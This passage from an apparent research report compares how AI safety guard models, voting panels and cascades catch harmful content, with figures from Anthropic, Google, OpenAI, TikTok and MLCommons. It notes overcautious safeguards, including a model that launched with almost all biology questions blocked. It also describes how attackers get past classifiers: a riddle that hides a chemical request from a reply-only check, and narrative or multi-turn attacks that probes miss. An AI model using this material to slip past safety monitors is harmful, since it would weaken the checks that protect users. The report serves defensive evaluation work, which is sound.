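| Signal for escalation | Finds comments that divide people | Cost score |
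|---|---|---|
| Overall probability near 50% | 0.46 | 0.504 |
| Undecided about specific kinds | 0.75 | 0.542 |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 0.546 |
| Perfect knowledge of the ratings | not applicable | 0.417 |

The better signal for human disagreement barely reduced cost. Yadav used the same costs as the worked example above and treated the share of raters who called a comment toxic as the probability that it is harmful. If half of the raters called it toxic, removing it costs 0.5 on average, the same as a review, so escalating it saves nothing. Automatic decisions have the highest average cost when a comment has a one-in-six chance of being harmful, where passing and removing it both cost 0.83.

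Escalating by the overall probability reduced losses from wrong decisions partly by accident. The model exaggerated toxicity so much that when it gave a probability of 50%, only about 24% of raters considered the comment toxic, which is fairly close to one in six. Once Yadav corrected the probabilities, escalating the comments nearest to 50% did slightly worse than choosing at random. An operator with accurate probabilities should instead calculate the expected loss from each automatic decision and escalate the decisions where it is highest.

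The signal for human disagreement didn't transfer to hate speech from another platform, where it scored 0.52, barely above chance. Repeated sampling would not have replaced that signal, because the model's probability typically varied by less than one percentage point when Yadav asked it the same question five times.

### Three judges and five levels of harm

Disagreement between judges can also become part of the label. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used three guard models to label about 1.27 million user requests and assistant replies concerning images. Qwen3Guard has three possible outputs and the other two guards have two each, so there are 12 possible combinations. The researchers used examples with known labels to measure how often the content that received each combination was unsafe, then grouped the combinations into five levels: safe core, safe-leaning disputed,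 boundary uncertain, unsafe-leaning disputed and unsafe core. The two core levels require a unanimous verdict.

This keeps information that a majority vote throws away, such as which guard dissented. When people compared two items from different levels, they agreed with the intended order 71% of the time, called a tie 18% and reversed the order 11%. The exact level was less reliable. People who assigned levels themselves matched the original label 52.5% of the time and came within one level 83.8% of the time.

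A guard model trained on these labels matched the levels people assigned somewhat better, 59.8% exactly and 91.7% within one level. It also predicted each original guard's verdict with 81% to 90% agreement. An operator could therefore run three guards once, to label the training data, and later estimate their disagreement from a single model. The middle levels are natural candidates for review, although the paper doesn't test an escalation rule.

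### Sampling until the votes settle

Taking a fixed number of votes uses as much compute on an obvious case as on a hard one. Sequential sampling instead draws one vote at a time and checks after each whether to continue. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines this with the option to decline to answer when the sampling budget is too small to determine which answer the model gives most often.

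Let g be the gap between the shares of the two most common answers after t samples. For a guard with two labels, the version of the rule used with real models has a margin of error of

m = 2 · √((1 − g²) / t).

The rule then works as follows.

1. It draws samples until g − m reaches a set threshold, which was 0.3 in the tests with real models.
2. It keeps sampling until it gets a run of identical answers, with the length of the run calculated from a target error rate. It then returns the majority of all the samples. If the budget runs out first, it also returns the majority.
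3. If g − m hasn't reached the threshold after a set number of samples, or if no suitable run length fits the budget, the rule checks whether the remaining N samples would be enough. With d equal to g − m, or to zero if that is negative, the condition for two labels is e^(−N·d²/2) ≤ target error rate. If it holds, the rule uses the whole budget and takes the majority. Otherwise it declines, and the operator can escalate.

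Suppose a guard flags a post in seven of its first eight runs. Then g is 0.75 and m is 0.47, so g minus m is 0.28, just below the threshold. If the ninth run also flags the post, the difference rises to 0.36 and the rule moves to step 2. If the votes stay evenly split, d is zero and the rule declines.

This practical version has no proven error bound. A stricter version does, but with ten possible answers it needs about 90 to 200 samples before it can leave step 1 when the gap is 0.8, and 1,600 to 2,000 when the gap is 0.4.

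The researchers tested the practical version on 80 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks, with up to 16 samples per question from Qwen2.5-7B. On the easier benchmark, the rule answered 81% of the questions with 93.8% accuracy, while taking the majority of all 16 samples on every question gave 88.8%. On the harder one, the rule answered half of the questions with 82.5% accuracy, compared with 73.8% for the majority on every question. With so few questions, chance could explain both differences. The rule declined 15 of the easier questions and 40 of the harder ones. The majority would have been right on 10 and 26 of these, about two thirds in each case, which is close to the share in Mehta's study.

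BARS's contribution is its ability to refuse to answer, since simpler rules save more samples. On the easier benchmark, an early-stopping rule that always answers matched the accuracy of the full 16-sample vote with an average of 2.8 samples per question, while BARS used 6.2.

The proofs assume that samples are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Separate runs of one model on the same prompt, each with a new seed, satisfy this assumption. A panel violates it because its members have different error rates and the operator can't draw new members indefinitely. Drawing several labels after a single chain of reasoning also violates it, and would make the rule stop early on what is effectively one vote.

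Even with independent samples, the rule identifies the model's most common answer, which may be wrong. In the earlier example of easy and hard prompts, the guard missed each hard prompt 70% of the time, a gap of 0.4 in favor of the wrong label. In the BARS simulations with that gap and a budget of 200 samples, the rule settled on an answer in 97% of cases. With a larger budget, the rule would therefore escalate fewer of the hard prompts and return the wrong label for almost all of them.

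### Errors that produce no disagreement

In the worked example, escalating every split vote still left 50 misses and 80 false alarms on which all three guards agreed. These errors account for 330 of the remaining cost of 590, and the votes do not distinguish them from correct unanimous decisions.

In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) measured how often a model's repeated answers to a medical question agree but are wrong. Qwen3-8B answered each question eight times. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions from the MedQA benchmark, and the shared answer was wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On a much harder set of expert questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. A rule that escalates only disagreements would have missed all of these errors.

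Checking with other models may not expose the errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three language-model judges 84 items that a cheap grading model had confidently gotten wrong. The judges repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. But human raters were unanimous on only 17 of the 84 items, so in many cases the judges may have been applying a reasonable reading of the instructions.

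Changing the input is one way to look for hidden errors. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) compares a model's decisions on a plain-English post and a mixed-language version of it, and sends the post to review if they differ. This can reveal a mistake that the model makes on every run of the original wording, but not one that it makes on both versions.

*Unanimously Wrong* goes further by challenging the unanimous answer. The system asks the model for search queries that might find evidence against that answer, retrieves documents, and has all eight samples answer again after seeing them. Wrong answers changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the time, and correct ones 3.3% to 5.5%. Using this test and a check on whether the eight explanations supported one another, the system answered 55% of the unanimous questions with an error rate of 9.0%. The guarantee attached to this result is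 only that the error rate is at most 15%, a limit the unanimous MedQA answers already met without a filter.

The same challenge could work badly in moderation. Wang and colleagues retrieved medical documents, but few posts have an outside source that settles whether they are harmful, so a guard would mostly receive arguments. In Hu and Qu's panel, a few unsupported opinions overturned most correct verdicts on harmless items. Challenging a guard this way would therefore make many sound decisions look doubtful.

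An operator can at least estimate the number of shared errors by having people review a random sample of unanimous decisions. In the worked example, all three guards passed 9,050 posts, 50 of them harmful. Reviewing a random 500 of these posts would cost 250 and find about three harmful ones, too few to estimate the rate precisely.

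## Deployed pipelines and what extra votes cost

A chat service or video platform that adds a vote pays for it on every input, and most inputs are harmless. The operators that have published details of their systems limit this cost with cascades, which send only a small share of inputs to the more expensive model. None of the four companies described here reports running several guard models on all its traffic and taking a majority vote. The companies measured nearly all the figures themselves.

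### Anthropic's four versions

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses classifiers to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compares four versions of this safeguard.

The oldest version had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply. Attackers got past it by disguising the reply. In one example, the user asks for the solution to a riddle about making "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift", and the model answers in the same terms. The riddle describes how to make hydrochloric acid, but the clues to this are in the prompt. The reply classifier receives only the reply, so running it five times would not help.

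The second version is a single exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt while the model is still writing. The third adds a first-stage classifier, which costs about a third as much, in front of a newer exchange classifier. The first stage checks all traffic and escalates about 10% of it. Anthropic explains in a summary of the work that many false alarms are acceptable at this first stage, because the user sees a refusal only if the second stage also flags the exchange.

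The fourth version, which Anthropic calls production-grade, replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activations. The probe reads every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model. The system then combines the two raw scores:

z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier).

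| Version | Compute (oldest = 100) | Production traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks found | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 |

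A jailbreak counts as serious here if it gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, and each of those answers scores at least half as high for harmful detail as the answer from a model without safeguards. Anthropic offered outside attackers up to $35,000 for finding one.

The drop in compute is large and plausible. An earlier Anthropic paper reported that such classifiers added 23% to the compute needed to run the model. If that holds for the oldest version in the table, the newest adds about 0.8%. But the cascade design accounts for only part of the saving. Compute fell by a factor of 5.4 between the second and third versions, and the newer exchange classifier alone accounts for a factor of three, which leaves about 1.8 for the cascade.

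The newest version refuses 500 exchanges per million, more than the 380 and 360 refused by the two versions before it. Cunningham and colleagues emphasize the improvement over the earlier paper's rate of 3,800 per million, but their own implementation of the old design refused only 730 per million. These rates include justified refusals, so the proportion of false alarms is unknown.

The jailbreak counts are too small to rank the versions. If the newest version were as vulnerable as the oldest, attackers would find an average of 3.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, but they would find one or none about 12% of the time. If it were as vulnerable as the two-stage cascade, they would find one or none almost half the time. Pooled results give slightly firmer evidence that reading whole exchanges helps. The three versions that read whole exchanges had 8 serious jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts,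 compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest version. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in this direction about one time in twenty.

Too much else changed between the tests to credit any one component. The four versions guarded three different Claude models, and the classifiers were based on newer models over time. For the last two versions, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and gave attackers sample questions with grading criteria. Participants in the bounty program found no jailbreak of the two-stage cascade that got detailed answers to all eight questions, but expert testers outside the program did find such jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

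### Why a probe and a classifier make a good pair

Cunningham and colleagues compared combinations on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attackers whose work they had kept out of the training data. They set each system to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chat. The average of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier let through the fewest attacks, far fewer than either did alone. Averaging the Haiku-based classifier with the smaller text classifier helped only modestly, even though the smaller classifier takes far more compute to run than the probe.

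The two text classifiers ranked the attacks in a similar order, from least to most suspicious, while the probe's ranking differed more. This may be because both classifiers are separate models reading the same text, whereas the probe reads the guarded model's activations as it answers. To answer the riddle about winter's breath, the guarded model has to work out that it concerns hydrochloric acid, and its activations may reflect this even though the wording doesn't. Averaging classifiers with similar rankings leaves less room for correction, although similar rankings don't necessarily mean shared errors.

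The probe alone stopped almost as many attacks as the Haiku-based classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. When their scores are combined, each can change the outcome when the other is wrong. Suppose the system refuses when the combined score is above zero, and the probe gives an exchange a score of 2. If the classifier gives it −3, the combined score is −0.25 and the exchange passes. If the classifier gives it −2, the combined score is 0.2 and the system refuses. In an ordinary cascade, the classifier would have overruled the probe and let the exchange through in both cases.

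Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for each pair using the same attacks they reported results on, which makes the pairs look better than they would on new attacks. The effect is probably small for the probe paired with the Haiku-based classifier, since equal weights did almost as well. They don't explain how they chose the weights of 0.55 and 0.45 for the production system.

The probe also averages its own token-by-token scores, because one refusal ends the reply and a single spurious spike could otherwise block a harmless answer. During training it averages the raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens, and in use it keeps a running average. Much shorter or longer averaging windows let more attacks through.

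In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has since deployed probes based on these findings in public versions of Gemini. The table compares their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model prompted to do the same job.

| Test inputs | Type of error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
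|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | false alarms | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless questions about security | false alarms | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Plain requests for attacks | misses | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns | misses | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | misses | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as narratives | misses | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Neither is better throughout. The probe missed far fewer known jailbreaks, while Flash missed about half as many of the narrative and multi-turn attacks.

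Google's cascade uses two thresholds. The probe passes requests with low scores, flags those with high scores, and sends only the uncertain ones in between to Flash. By contrast, Anthropic's probe can pass an exchange but can't refuse one on its own. Deferring about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower weighted error rate than using either the probe or Flash alone. Deferring more raised the error, presumably because Flash then decided cases on which the probe was more accurate.

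Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost. Deferring 8% of requests would cost about a twelfth as much as Flash if all requests were equally long, so the one-fiftieth figure probably refers to a setting that defers fewer or shorter requests. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the exact best setting is uncertain. The researchers say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

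### Claude Fable 5 and the price of a wide margin

Anthropic kept the two-stage design for Claude Fable 5, a much more capable model that it released in 2026. According to the security news site SC Media, the first stage screens the model's internal activations for signs of misuse and the second uses a classifier. But the system can now send a flagged request to a less capable Claude model instead of refusing it, so a user whose request is flagged by mistake still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one.

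When false alarms are less disruptive, it is reasonable to flag more requests. In a July 2026 post on its cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic described a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers deliberately block, and said it had made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch to another model. Up to 5% of sessions is a much larger share than 0.05% of exchanges, but one session can contain many exchanges, and the Fable safeguards also cover cybersecurity and much more of biology.

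Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic later reduced the false alarms by redefining what the classifier should catch. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice, used the new rules to produce training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this reduced the number of switches for biology requests by about 85%. Extra votes under the old rules could not have achieved this, because those rules required every voter to flag such questions.

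Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but says the safeguards still trigger more readily than those of Claude Opus 5. A pair of benchmark scores suggests how much the safeguards hinder legitimate work. Kelly reports on the blog of the software company Waxell that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer tasks, with its public safeguards and 60.9% with the looser ones that vetted users get.

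### First stages at OpenAI and TikTok

OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to identify content about subjects such as biology and self-harm, according to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). A model called Safety Reasoner then checks that content against a detailed written policy. A homework question about viruses would probably reach this second stage along with a request about weapons, so the cost of running it depends on how often the subject comes up.

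In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute. OpenAI often begins with strict policies and heavy use of its Safety Reasoner, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks in production. The 16% isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's estimated 0.8%. Anthropic's figure covers a single safeguard against one group of weapons, while OpenAI also uses Safety Reasoner to check images and video as the models generate them.

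*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage pipeline at TikTok. The first stage compares each new video with a bank of known high-risk videos and filters out 97.5% of the traffic as low-risk. A language model that can process images judges the rest. In live tests on 12 kinds of violation, the system acted on 41% more videos, and precision, the share of those actions that were right, rose by 19%.

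The paper reports that the cascade used 1.5% as much compute as running the language model on every video. This is hard to reconcile with the 2.5% of videos that still reach the model, which should require at least 2.5% of the compute unless they take less than average to process.

None of these figures includes the harmful videos that the first stage discarded. The offline test used 50,000 videos that had already passed that stage, so it could not measure how many harmful ones the stage missed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the first stage may discard harmful videos.

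The TikTok team also tried averaging two answers from the same model, one on whether the video broke the rules and one on a specific violation. The best of four ways to combine them raised a measure of ranking quality from 68.73 to 68.83 out of 100, and none raised the F1 score. Both answers came from the same model and the same video, which may explain why combining them helped much less than combining a probe with a separate classifier.

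### An ensemble that grades chatbots

MLCommons, an industry association that runs AI benchmarks, uses an ensemble to grade chatbots on safety. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the ensemble, which includes fine-tuned guard models and general models with special instructions. MLCommons considered several ways of combining their verdicts and favored those that missed the fewest unsafe responses and gave the most repeatable results. It keeps the chosen method and the models secret so that developers can't use the same ensemble as a filter and get a perfect score.

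The ensemble's drawback is a high rate of false alarms. Ghosh and colleagues argue that these have little effect on the grades, because a grade compares a chatbot's rate of unsafe replies with a reference system's, and false alarms inflate both rates. But false alarms also make the two systems look more alike. Suppose 1% of the reference system's replies are unsafe and 4% of a chatbot's are. The true ratio is 4, which earns the lowest grade, "Poor". If the ensemble catches every unsafe reply but also flags 3% of safe ones, the measured rates are 3.97% and 6.88%. The ratio falls to 1.7, and the chatbot gets "Fair".

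The top grade, "Excellent", requires at most 0.1% unsafe replies. An ensemble that wrongly flags more than 0.1% of safe replies would keep even a chatbot that never gave an unsafe reply from earning that grade. A rule that minimizes misses is suited to finding rare failures but not to confirming that a system almost never fails.

### Counting the calls

Five votes from one guard model cost five calls. For a cascade, let c be the price of the first stage, as a share of one call to the second, and let q be the share of inputs that it escalates. The average cost per input, in second-stage calls, is

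c + q.

With a first stage at a third of the second stage's price and 10% escalation, as in Anthropic's third version, the cascade costs an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of a second-stage call. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so cutting its price saves more than cutting the escalation rate by the same proportion. The cascade should be 2.3 times cheaper than running the second stage on everything, somewhat better than the factor of 1.8 that Anthropic's rounded figures imply.

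A probe reduces c almost to zero. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token. If a probe screens every input and escalates 5.5% of them, the cascade uses about 0.055 of a call per input. Taking five votes on each escalated input would raise that to about 0.28, still far less than one call on every input.

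The price of a call can vary greatly between models. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, GPT-4o-mini scored 200 queries and GPT-4.1 scored them again as a check. The reported cost per 1,000 queries was $0.017 for GPT-4o-mini alone and $0.24 for both models, so adding one stronger voter made the process about 14 times as expensive.

A second reading by the same model can take less time than a full call if it reuses earlier computation. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports times for an eight-billion-parameter model that judges images with text. A separate safety check took 95.8 milliseconds, or 45.3 if the model reused its stored processing of the image. A probe added only 0.23 milliseconds. But at a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the probe caught 41.3% of harmful cases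 on one benchmark and 29.9% on another, compared with 52.9% and 55.8% for the separate check.

### Waiting for the slowest vote

An operator can run five votes at the same time, so the delay is that of the slowest call instead of the sum of all five. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026) describes an image checker that tests many rules in parallel, and estimates its delay by adding up the time of the slowest call in each stage. The checker still takes 8.6 to 11.6 seconds per image because each stage has to wait for the one before it.

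The slowest of several calls can be much slower than a typical one. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a small prompt filter with a median delay of 41 milliseconds, but one request in a hundred takes longer than 326 milliseconds. If five such filters run in parallel and their delays are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds 326 milliseconds is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. The median wait for all five also rises, to a delay that a single filter exceeds only 13% of the time.

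A majority rule can avoid much of this delay because the system can answer as soon as three votes agree. When all five voters would agree, the system waits only for the third-fastest call, which has the same median delay as a single call and much rarer long delays. Under the one-flag rule, the system has to collect all five votes before it can pass a harmless input.

When calls run one after another, their delays add up. In the test with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, the median delay rose from 667 milliseconds for the first model alone to 1,831 for both. A cascade has the same problem, but only on the inputs it escalates. OpenAI sometimes avoids the wait by running Safety Reasoner asynchronously, so the user gets the reply at once and OpenAI can still intervene if the reasoner finds a problem. Some users may then see harmful content before the system acts.

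A call to a guard model is fast when the model doesn't write out any reasoning. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports 50 to 90 milliseconds for guards with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and about 4 milliseconds for a probe that shares the guarded model's processing. Calls with written reasoning take much longer. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) built a guard that generates arguments for both a safe and an unsafe reading of the prompt before classifying it. It took 0.664 seconds per prompt on a single high-end graphics processor, compared with 0.067 seconds for a guard without reasoning.

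### False alarms in a million items

Harm is rare in most traffic, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Suppose 0.1% of a million items are harmful, so there are 1,000 harmful items and 999,000 harmless ones. A guard with a 1% false-alarm rate wrongly flags 9,990 items. If it also catches 90% of the harmful items, or 900, only about 8% of its flags are correct.

This total depends heavily on the voting rule. If the five independent voters in the earlier table of flags each had the same 1% rate, they would produce about 49,000 false alarms among these items when one flag is enough and about 980 when two are required. If the voters shared errors, both totals would be closer to the single guard's 9,990.

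A cascade can have a high false-alarm rate in its first stage because the second stage rechecks the items it escalates. Escalating 10% of a million items sends 100,000 to the second stage, which a model can handle but human reviewers usually can't. If the second stage alone decides what to flag, the cascade can't raise more false alarms than that stage would if it read everything. Anthropic's weighted average doesn't have this limit, because the probe's score can push an exchange over the threshold.

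When choosing thresholds for the Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues weighted the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as a miss rate. The selected probe still wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests, or about 7,000 per million. Anthropic's production system refuses 500 exchanges per million in total, so its mistaken refusals can't exceed that rate.

### The same budget spent three ways

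An operator who can afford five calls to a small guard could instead buy one call to a stronger guard, or combine the two in a cascade. Suppose the small guard misses 10% of harmful items, and the stronger one misses 5% but costs five times as much per call. In the cascade, the small guard uses a looser threshold, so it misses only 3% of harmful items but escalates 10% of all traffic to the stronger guard. These numbers are invented. The rows for correlated votes use the beta-binomial model from earlier.

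| Choice | Cost, in small-guard calls | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| One small guard | 1 | 10% |
| Majority of five small guards, independent errors | 5 | 0.9% |
| Majority of five, error correlation 0.25 | 5 | 5.6% |
| Majority of five, error correlation 0.5 | 5 | 8.4% |
| One stronger guard | 5 | 5% |
| Cascade of small and stronger guard | 1.5 | 5% to 8% |

Five votes are the best buy only if the voters' errors are nearly independent. In mixed panels, researchers measured average correlations of 0.33 for false alarms on harm labels and 0.39 for sentence comparisons, which are too high. In this example, one stronger guard would miss fewer harmful items for the same money. The cascade might do slightly worse than the stronger guard, but it costs less than a third as much. Its miss rate depends on whether the stronger guard would also have missed the 3% that the small guard lets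 through.

The comparison depends on finding a guard that is twice as accurate, and a larger model may not be. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares two sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard, its open models for applying written safety policies. On OpenAI's strictest internal test, the 120-billion-parameter version scored 46.3% and the 20-billion-parameter version scored 43.6%. They tied on one public moderation benchmark, and the smaller one was slightly ahead on another. Training for the task mattered more than size, as the general-purpose model underlying the larger version scored only 32.5% on the internal test. OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform these reasoning models.

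Reasoning doesn't reliably improve accuracy either. The reasoning guard from Islam and colleagues takes as long as ten calls to a guard without reasoning. Across nine combinations of training and test data, its F1 score averaged 1.5 points higher than that of a version trained to give only the label and a short explanation. The two versions also differed in how the training weighted errors, so reasoning may not account for the whole gain. With ordinary training, adding the same kind of reasoning lowered the score in eight of the nine combinations. Ten greedy votes from the guard without reasoning would probably be a worse use of the time, since they would nearly always be identical.

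A cascade also reduces the compute a panel needs, because the panel reads only the suspicious items. In the example above, three different stronger guards could vote on the escalated 10%, and the whole cascade would use the compute of 2.5 small-guard calls per item, half of what five small guards would use on everything. Anthropic's production system already does something similar with two voters, one of which adds almost no compute.
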